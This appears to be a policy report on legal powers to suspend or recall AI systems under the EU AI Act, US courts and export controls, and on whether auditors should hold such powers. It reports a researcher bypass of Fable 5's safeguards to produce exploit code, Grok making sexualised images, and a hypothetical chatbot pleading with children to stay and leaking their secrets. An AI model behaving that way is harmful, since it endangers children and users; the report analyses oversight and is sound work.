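The EU's AI Act creates separate powers over AI systems and AI models. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

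Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice prohibited by Article 5. If nobody objects, the other member states must take matching measures; otherwise, the Commission decides whether the national ban was justified. The operator has a right to be heard and can go to the national courts. If one company makes both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office can supervise.

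This power fits Grok's case much better now than in January 2026, because a ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. An authority no longer has to argue about whether such a function is illegal. Tobin could also come under Article 79 if an authority concluded that its pleading met all the conditions of the ban on manipulation.

Articles 92 and 93 give the Commission powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the provider's interfaces or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to test the model. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a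 provider that refuses, up to the same maximum as for a breach of the copyright duties. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

Of the powers described here, this one provides most explicitly for outside technical evidence before a withdrawal. The Commission has been able to use it only since August 2026, so it has almost no track record. It covers the model, not the product. If Tobin's operator caused the pleading with its own instructions and memory settings, withdrawing the underlying model would harm every other company that builds on it.

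### Injunctions in the United States

No American regulator has a general power to suspend a chatbot, so the usual way to suspend one is through a court injunction. Under Adam's Law, California's Attorney General and the families of harmed children can seek an injunction, but the act is so new that nobody has obtained one yet.

A California judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, considers how likely the claimant is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. If a public prosecutor sues under a statute that expressly provides for injunctions and shows a reasonable probability of winning, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days.

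In California, an appeal generally suspends an injunction that requires the defendant to do something, but not one that forbids it to do something. An order to stop offering Tobin's memory function to children would therefore probably remain in force during an appeal, whereas an order to rebuild the function might not. The operator could argue that Tobin's replies are speech under the First Amendment. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, but no higher court has settled the question.

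An audit could make a large difference when a judge has to act within days on sworn statements from both sides. The judge would have good reason to give weight to a signed report showing that Tobin pleaded in 40 of 60 long conversations. But the Attorney General may have seen only the operator's summary of it.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The most drastic American intervention came through export control law, which normally governs the sale of goods and technology abroad. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

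The letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

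Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology.

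The harder legal question is whether answering a user abroad counts as an export. The user receives an answer but not the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority plausible but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend these controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

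Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as enabling a working cyberweapon, while Anthropic called it a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that less capable models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code.

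Both sides agreed that the bypass worked but disagreed about how much it mattered. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. This was red-teaming rather than an audit, because no one had agreed on how serious a bypass had to be before a model should be taken off the market. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. If such a scale had existed in June, an independent auditor could at least have told the two sides how far apart they were.

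Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. S&P Global (2026) also reports that Kessler confirmed other departments had not reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it.

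Export decisions are exempt from the statute under which people normally challenge federal agencies, including its chapter on judicial review, as the text on GovInfo shows. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that case is harder to bring. Legion LegalTech, a customer, tried on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the order's legality remains undecided.

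On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1 with no nationality check. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, which include earlier government access to new models and faster warnings about bypasses. S&P Global describes the restriction as only "partially reversed", perhaps because Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos.

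Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the replies that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The second claim matters more because, if exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

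The order was fast, which was valuable if the government's account of the danger is right. But the government published no test and stated no condition for the model's return, and there was no realistic way to appeal. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreigners. The threat of another letter may now achieve much of what an order would. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread.

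### What blocking does to users

Italy's ChatGPT order affected one country without warning, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In the first version of their study, from 2023, Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions, including Tor, which hides a user's location, rose significantly, according to search and network data.

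A later version, with more than 36,000 developers, found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The estimate of a 50% fall is therefore not a safe guide to the effect of a block. The finding on workarounds is easier to believe, because when only one country loses a service, people there can appear to be somewhere else, and a lonely fifteen-year-old may be as motivated to do so as a programmer.

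These studies measured the harms of the block, not its benefits. Nobody appears to have measured whether Italians' personal data was safer during those four weeks. To measure the benefits of the Grok blocks, researchers would need to know how many abusive images users made of Indonesians or Malaysians before, during and after the blocks. Users in other countries could still make such images throughout.

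Suspending a model can also disrupt businesses that use it. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their software, such as a sales platform or an automated agent, could call Fable 5 without their staff noticing, and that switching to another model might require new checks. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often, so the Amazon bypass continued to affect programmers after the suspension ended.

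When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the month of the Italian order, many users reacted as if a partner had changed or died. If a regulator suspended Tobin overnight, it would cut off some people who talk to it every evening, including a few in crisis. That is a reason to require a warning and a link to human help, but it doesn't justify leaving the pleading in place.

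### How much to stop

Authorities can suspend a whole service or a single function, or block access from one country or by one age group. The cases show that how much an order actually blocks depends heavily on which functions, countries and age groups the provider can tell apart.

| Case | Evidence behind it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Press reports of a bug, regulator's inquiry | The service in one country | Four weeks |
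| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | The companies' answers, regulator's inquiry | App downloads in one country, but not at first the website | Still in force in March 2026 |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Images in public view | The chatbot in each country | 22 and 12 days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Amazon's report, government assessment | Two models worldwide | 18 days until the controls ended |
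| Grok Bot, Ireland, 2026 | Regulator's concern, basis not public | One use of data | Continuing in mid-November |

OpenAI could block users in Italy because internet addresses show roughly where people are. Anthropic had no comparable signal for nationality, so an order about foreigners also shut out Americans. Age is harder to determine than location but easier than nationality. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 after lawsuits and public pressure, though no order required it. Such a limit works only as well as the age check, and a strict check requires adults to hand over more personal data.

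Stopping one function is usually the best choice if tests can tie the fault to it. Removing Grok's ability to undress people in photographs would not stop it from answering questions. Tobin pleaded with children to stay, but only when its memory was on, so a court could order the operator to switch off only memory for children while it looked for a repair. An audit would help most here, because press reports can reveal the pleading, but identifying the component that causes it takes controlled tests. If the auditor can't isolate the cause, or if Tobin starts pleading again with memory off, stopping the service for all children becomes easier to justify.

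### Models that nobody can recall

All these measures depend on a provider, an app store or a network that can cut off access, but an open-weight model can run without any of them. datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's language model and code are freely available to use and modify. Anyone who has downloaded the files can run them without contacting DeepSeek, and smaller versions work offline on an ordinary laptop.

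The Garante's order covered the processing of data within DeepSeek's own service. An Italian company that runs the same weights on its own server in Milan sends no data to China, and the order doesn't apply to it. The company is responsible for its own compliance with the GDPR. This scope is sensible for a complaint about data transfers but poor if the fault is in the model itself.

Under the AI Act, a recall means getting a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has the files and can't disable them on other people's computers. An authority can order the developer to stop distributing the model and ask hosting sites to delete it, making it harder to find. It can also act against each company that offers a product built on the weights. A court could still suspend Tobin if it ran on an open model, but a hobbyist could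 use the same weights for a new character the next day, with no audited version, company address or record of users. An authority therefore needs evidence of dangers in the weights before the developer releases the model.

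## Whether auditors could hold the power to suspend

No AI law in force appears to let a private auditor order a company to suspend a system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding power or duty to stop something. The powers belong to public authorities, and the duties fall on the companies that make, sell or use the system. The survey doesn't cover every country or include the Illinois audit law and Adam's Law, neither of which gives auditors that power.

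### Who has argued for it, and who against

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make the nearest serious proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Under their plan, companies would have to hire a private regulator, which the government would license and could authorise to "collect fines or impose requirements". An order to pause a system could count as a requirement, though Hadfield and Clark don't say so explicitly. In an example that goes nearly as far, a private regulator of self-driving cars might monitor driving data for dangerous behaviour and then alter the cars' software itself.

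The government would set the results that private regulators had to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate, and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve them. Hadfield and Clark also want companies to be able to switch regulators fairly easily, because competition should make the service better and cheaper. But if private regulators could suspend a system, a company that received a stop order could escape it by moving to a more lenient regulator, unless the law made the order binding until someone had reviewed it.

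Other supporters of private oversight would not give auditors the power to suspend a system. In Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, Dean Ball proposes protecting certified AI developers from tort claims (lawsuits for harm). A private body could revoke that protection if a developer broke the standards. Tobin's operator could then keep Tobin running but would be easier to sue. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would have qualified third parties test the largest models but leave the power to block a model with the government. That power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three, so it would not apply to Tobin's pleading.

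Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers should not choose and pay the organisations that certify them, because competition for their business rewards leniency. The objection is stronger if the organisation can also suspend its client's product. Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, supports private governance but accepts that it needs government backing. Its *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

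Audits inside a company can take effect more immediately. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes reviews of whether staff understand the research that AI does for them. Limits imposed after a failed audit would stay in force during an appeal. But the company's engineering and research leaders would enforce the limits, and the auditors would only monitor compliance.

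### Four ways to connect an audit to a stop

Suppose Tobin's auditor finds that the chatbot repeats one child's secrets to another. A legislature could attach any of four consequences to that finding:

1. The auditor orders the operator to stop, and the operator must obey.
2. The auditor withdraws a certificate that the operator needs in order to offer Tobin.
3. The auditor must alert a regulator, which has to decide quickly.
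4. The auditor reports the finding, and others may use it as evidence.

A direct order from an auditor would be the fastest option, because the person who found the leak could stop it the same afternoon. But it would also give a private firm control over a service it neither owns nor is responsible for. Perez warns that each additional body with the power to stop a system is one more that an impostor can imitate. If thirty audit firms could shut down chatbots, operators would need a reliable way to check within minutes that an order was genuine.

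A duty to alert leaves the decision to suspend with a public official. American financial auditors already have such a duty under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act that management won't correct must report it to the company's board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the SEC within another business day, whether or not the auditor resigns. Investors and the company can't sue the auditor over what that report contains.

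AI proposals include similar reporting but not the deadlines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, the federal draft, under which licensed auditors would check large developers twice a year. A federal centre would review the results and could refer matters to the Attorney General. An early version of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would have required yearly audit results to go to the state's Attorney General, but the legislature removed the audit requirement. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can formally warn the Commission's AI Office about a general-purpose model. Perez notes that the panel can't compel access to the model or require anyone to act on the warning.

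Today, an audit usually serves only as evidence. This requires the least of the auditor, but nobody has to act on the findings. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which will run from 2027 to 2030, is weaker still. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations, but Perez explains that their evidence is admissible only in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage. The law excludes it from the state's own enforcement cases, so the officials with the power to act can't rely on it there.

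### What a notified body can withdraw

Among private organisations, European notified bodies come closest to having the power to stop a product. Under Article 44(3) of the AI Act, a notified body that finds a certified system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and its decision must be open to appeal. The EU's medical device regulation contains almost the same rule.

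A notified body withdraws the certificate it issued rather than ordering a manufacturer to stop selling. Without a valid certificate, the manufacturer may not put most of the riskier medical devices on the EU market. If it keeps selling them, public authorities have to enforce the ban. They also have to deal with products already in use, since withdrawing a certificate doesn't remove an implant from a patient or disable software in a hospital. In the PIP case, the certifier had not discovered the fraud, and France's medicines agency took the breast implants off the market in March 2010.

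The method fails where a product can be sold without a certificate. Tobin doesn't need one in Europe, so an auditor there has no required certificate to withdraw. If Tobin's operator lost its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for managing AI, it would have to change its website and perhaps explain the loss to a few business customers, but children could still talk to Tobin. California's voluntary scheme has the same weakness, because the text of SB 813 on GovBuddy does not make an audit "a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system.

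A legislature could give auditors the power to suspend by requiring certification. California, for example, could forbid operators to offer companion chatbots to children without a current certificate. An auditor could then block children's access to a chatbot, but not adults', by withdrawing the certificate. However, every operator, including those with safe products, would have to pass an audit before serving any children, and few auditors are available to examine them.

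Insurance could have a similar effect. Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, and an insurer could make continued cover depend on the developer fixing faults. If a developer couldn't operate without cover, cancellation would work much like the loss of a certificate. An insurer has a better reason than a paid auditor to take those faults seriously, because it pays the claims. Weil concedes that this incentive disappears for the worst catastrophes, which would bankrupt the insurer whether or not it had been careful.

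In Germany, an inspector from a private organisation who finds a car unsafe to drive must remove its inspection sticker and notify the registration office at once. The office can then ban the car from the road. This division of work suits faults that an expert can recognise by following a checklist. Whether it would suit chatbots depends largely on whether their faults are of that kind.

### What the law lets private bodies decide

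European and American courts have allowed private bodies to help with regulation but have objected when those bodies gained the power to decide.

The leading European case is *Meroni*, from 1958. The authority that ran Europe's coal and steel market had handed a scheme of levies on scrap metal to private bodies. The Court of Justice held that the authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, which judges could review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy. In 2014 the court upheld the power of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to ban certain bets on falling share prices in an emergency, because the legislation set detailed conditions and courts could review a ban. ESMA is a public body, so a private auditor would have a weaker case. In a 2024 ruling on the failing Spanish bank Banco Popular, the court stressed that an EU agency's plan for the bank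 had become binding only when the Commission endorsed it.

These rulings limit the EU's institutions, and national parliaments have their own constitutions to consider. But the distinction in *Meroni* is still useful for AI audits. An auditor applies a narrow rule when checking whether Tobin repeats a deleted conversation, but comes much closer to making policy when deciding how much flattery is "disproportionate".

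In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, with the agreement of miners' representatives, fix hours and wages for everyone else. The court objected to giving private people power over a business whose interests might conflict with theirs. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the court upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, but it only advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decision.

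A closer parallel to a suspension order is a November 2024 ruling in which a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. The ruling was preliminary, but the judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body can't put a firm out of business without prior government review. An auditor that could shut down a chatbot company's only product would face the same argument. Those cases concern powers that Congress created. A California law would have to satisfy the state's own rules on delegation and the constitutional right to due process, which also binds states.

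Due process normally requires a hearing before the government takes something away. In emergencies, courts let officials act first, for example by destroying rotten food, if the owner can challenge them afterwards. If a chatbot's replies count as protected speech, a stop order would resemble censorship in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case there. Under that rule, an auditor would need a government lawyer ready to go to court within days.

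European law would also require the order to be no broader than necessary, which favours stopping one function rather than the whole service. An intermediate step is to suspend the registration of new users, which would spare people who already depend on the product. According to Perez, China's 2026 rules for human-like chatbots allow regulators to do this.

A legislature would also have to decide who pays when an auditor wrongly suspends a system. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a wrongful ten-day suspension could cost it $14 million in sales. An audit firm that charged several hundred thousand dollars for its work couldn't cover many claims of that size. If the law gave the firm immunity, the operator would bear the whole loss from the firm's error. If the state paid, officials would want to approve the order first, and the decision would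 no longer be the auditor's.

### Ten dangerous systems among two hundred

Even a fairly good audit would stop many safe products. Suppose 200 chatbots are on the market and ten are dangerous. An audit that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 10% of the rest would stop eight dangerous systems and 19 safe ones, so about 30% of its stops would be correct. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI audits.

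The result is so poor because dangerous systems are rare. If complaints had already narrowed the 200 systems to 20, including all ten dangerous ones, the same audit would correctly stop eight systems and wrongly stop one. Auditors should therefore treat a failed routine audit with no earlier warning signs more cautiously than one that confirms what parents have been reporting for weeks.

A second test also helps. If both tests have the same error rates and their errors are independent, a dangerous system has a 64% chance of failing both (0.8 × 0.8), and a safe one has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1). A rule that requires two failures would stop, on average, 6.4 dangerous systems and 1.9 safe ones.

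Two auditors who use the same test conversations, or the same AI model to grade the replies, will often make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the chance that both fail a safe system is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, and the chance that both fail a dangerous one is 0.64 + 0.16*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.44, which Ghanem and Al-Bander cite for nine AI judges, the second test prevents only about half of the wrongful stops.

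| Rule | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed test | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| Two failed tests, independent errors | 6.4 | 1.9 | 77% |
| Two failed tests, correlation of 0.44 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 43% |
| Two failed tests, identical errors | 8 | 19 | 30% |

The best rule also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *B* be the harm prevented by stopping a dangerous system, and *C* the harm done by stopping a safe one. Stopping systems after one failed test has a net benefit of 8*B* − 19*C*, while waiting for an independent second failure has a net benefit of 6.4*B* − 1.9*C*. The first is larger when 1.6*B* is more than 17.1*C*, or when *B* is more than about 10.7 times *C*. Counting the harm that dangerous systems do before the second result arrives would lower this threshold.

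A threshold of about ten to one would rule out most sudden shutdowns of popular services, but it is much easier to meet for a limited suspension. Switching off Tobin's memory for children for a week costs the operator little, and every user can still talk to it. If that also prevents most of the harm, one failed test may be enough to justify it. Shutting down the whole service would usually require a second test, run by a different team with its own conversations and a grader from another company.

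### Speed, expertise and fear

The best argument for giving auditors the power to suspend a system is the delay in stopping harmful ones. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but did not happen, and 506 of those lacked legal authority rather than technical means. Two language models did most of the coding, and Perez chose to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the number of legal gaps. The finding still suggests that harmful systems often keep running because nobody has clear authority to intervene. But it doesn't show that auditors should have that authority, since a legislature could give it to a regulator.

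Auditors also know more about the system than officials do. The auditor who spent eleven weeks with Tobin's logs understands the fault better than an official who has just read about it. Weil replies that the government would need similar expertise to notice when a private verifier was too lenient, and would then have less reason to hire one. This goes slightly too far, because a small public team could test auditors with planted faults and repeat a sample of their work without examining every chatbot itself. But that team would still need enough skill to judge an urgent finding, and so could also decide whether to suspend the system.

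Some regulators do very little with the evidence they receive, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring law showed. Supporters of auditor power can fairly object that alerting such a regulator may achieve little. A deadline to respond and a duty to publish reasons would put some pressure on the regulator. The law could also let an auditor ask a judge to order the regulator to respond, which would address inaction without giving the auditor a regulator's powers.

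One argument against letting auditors suspend a system is that the operator hires them. An operator that expects only a critical report may accept a strict auditor, but one that could lose its product overnight will look much harder for a lenient one. Assigning auditors at random would reduce that problem, but an auditor would still have a strong reason to write "needs improvement" if it knew that writing "fail" would shut down the service and start a lawsuit.

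Auditors in Gujarat behaved much like this when their readings had legal consequences, reporting suspiciously many just below the pollution limit. Auditors with the power to suspend a system could therefore give fewer honest warnings than auditors who only have a duty to report. One remedy is to have the auditor state facts, such as "Tobin repeated another user's secret in three of 500 tests", and leave the verdict to someone else. The auditor could still distort the facts, but someone else could repeat the test to check them.

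Liability can make auditors too lenient or too harsh. They will rarely stop a system if operators can sue over wrongful stops but families can't sue over missed dangers, and they will stop too many if only families can sue. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) concludes that a proposal for strict liability in financial markets, which would make gatekeepers pay for failures even without negligence, doesn't transfer well to those who vet AI. It prefers accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for notified bodies, with a committee inside the client company to help its managers understand the findings. The protection in section 10A is a good model for urgent warnings. Auditors who report honestly to the regulator should be safe from lawsuits, but not those who invent results or skip tests.

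On balance, there is a better case for a duty to alert. It makes use of the auditor's knowledge when it matters and makes a public official responsible for the decision. But it works only if the official acts, so the deadline for acting matters as much as the duty to alert.

### Which findings justify an emergency

An emergency stop makes sense when the evidence is clear, the harm is serious and imminent, money can't make up for it later, and the stop would end it. Perez begins with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. Few findings about chatbots are as simple, and the four subjects of an AI audit differ a good deal.

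A privacy leak is the only finding here for which a direct order from the auditor would be easy to defend on practical grounds. If Tobin tells one child what another confided, a single reply proves the leak, and the disclosure can't be undone. The operator can prevent further leaks by turning off memory, with little disruption to anyone. This finding should trigger an alert within hours. A finding that the developer wrote a poor justification for using forum posts makes a weaker case for such an order. The posts have been in the model for months, lawyers disagree about the legal test, and another month will change little.

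**Manipulation** is a harder case because the evidence that Tobin's pleading damages children is indirect, and any harm builds up over months. That doesn't justify an emergency shutdown of the service, though the auditor should still alert the regulator, which could seek a narrower order. But if Tobin encourages a child to attempt suicide, nobody should wait for a study of long-term effects. A stop can also apply to a single conversation. California's PAUSE Act, a bill that failed in 2026, would have silenced a companion chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Perez points out that the moderator would have worked for the operator or acted as its agent, so the company would still have made the decision.

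**Bias** findings seldom justify an emergency suspension, because the result can depend on which measure of fairness the auditor chose. Hadfield and Clark, who would give private regulators wide powers elsewhere, argue that discrimination should be judged by regulators, judges and juries who answer to the public, and that technical standards are the wrong way to regulate it. An employer can also keep the tool running but pause rejections while people review them. The exception is bias in a safety feature. If Tobin offered a crisis line to almost everyone except teenagers who wrote in one dialect, those teenagers would be in immediate danger, and the auditor should report it as a safety fault.

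Copyright is the weakest case for giving auditors the power to suspend a system. If a chatbot reproduces a publisher's novel, the publisher loses money, and a court can usually award damages later. The operator can block the book's text within days, and a rightsholder who needs faster relief can ask a judge for an injunction. An auditor who suspended a service used by millions over a disputed passage would be deciding a legal question that the courts have not settled.

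Other faults may be more urgent than anything in these four subjects. Grok's sexualised images of children were plainly illegal, and each new one did further harm. A list of emergency triggers should include such faults, along with the cyber and biological dangers that Amodei has in mind. The legislature should write the list, because CDT finds little agreement on the key risks of AI, and auditors who chose their own triggers would choose different ones from each other.

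### Deadlines, appeals and reopening

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, has the most precise appeals timetable of the proposals Perez examined. After an incident that the bill covers, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or shut down its technology. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, with the order in force in the meantime. It could then take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

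That last rule is sensible in a real emergency, since otherwise every company would appeal to buy time. But it is hard on a company that did nothing wrong, especially since the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for reopening. Perez would require every emergency order to give reasons, name the activity that must stop, and state what the company must do to resume and who may certify that it has done so. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary.

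For Tobin's leak, the auditor might have 24 hours to send the Attorney General the transcripts, the version record and an estimate of how often the leak occurs. The Attorney General would then have 48 hours to ask a judge for a temporary order or publish reasons for not asking. The order would require the operator to turn off memory for all users for 14 days. The operator would also have to preserve the faulty version and its logs during that time, because a hurried repair could destroy evidence either side needs on appeal.

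The law must also specify what happens if the Attorney General misses the deadline. An automatic suspension would protect children if the Attorney General failed to act, but it would turn the auditor's finding into an order that no official had reviewed, which is close to what the appeals court rejected in FINRA's case. Sending the auditor's file straight to a judge, who could hear the operator the same day, would be safer.

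A second auditor, whom the operator did not choose, should test the repair, because the first has a reputation to defend and might be slow to accept that the fault is gone. Even if 3,000 attempts to extract another user's secrets all failed, the leak rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. The judge would have to decide whether that was low enough to turn the memory back on, and might well restore it for adults first.
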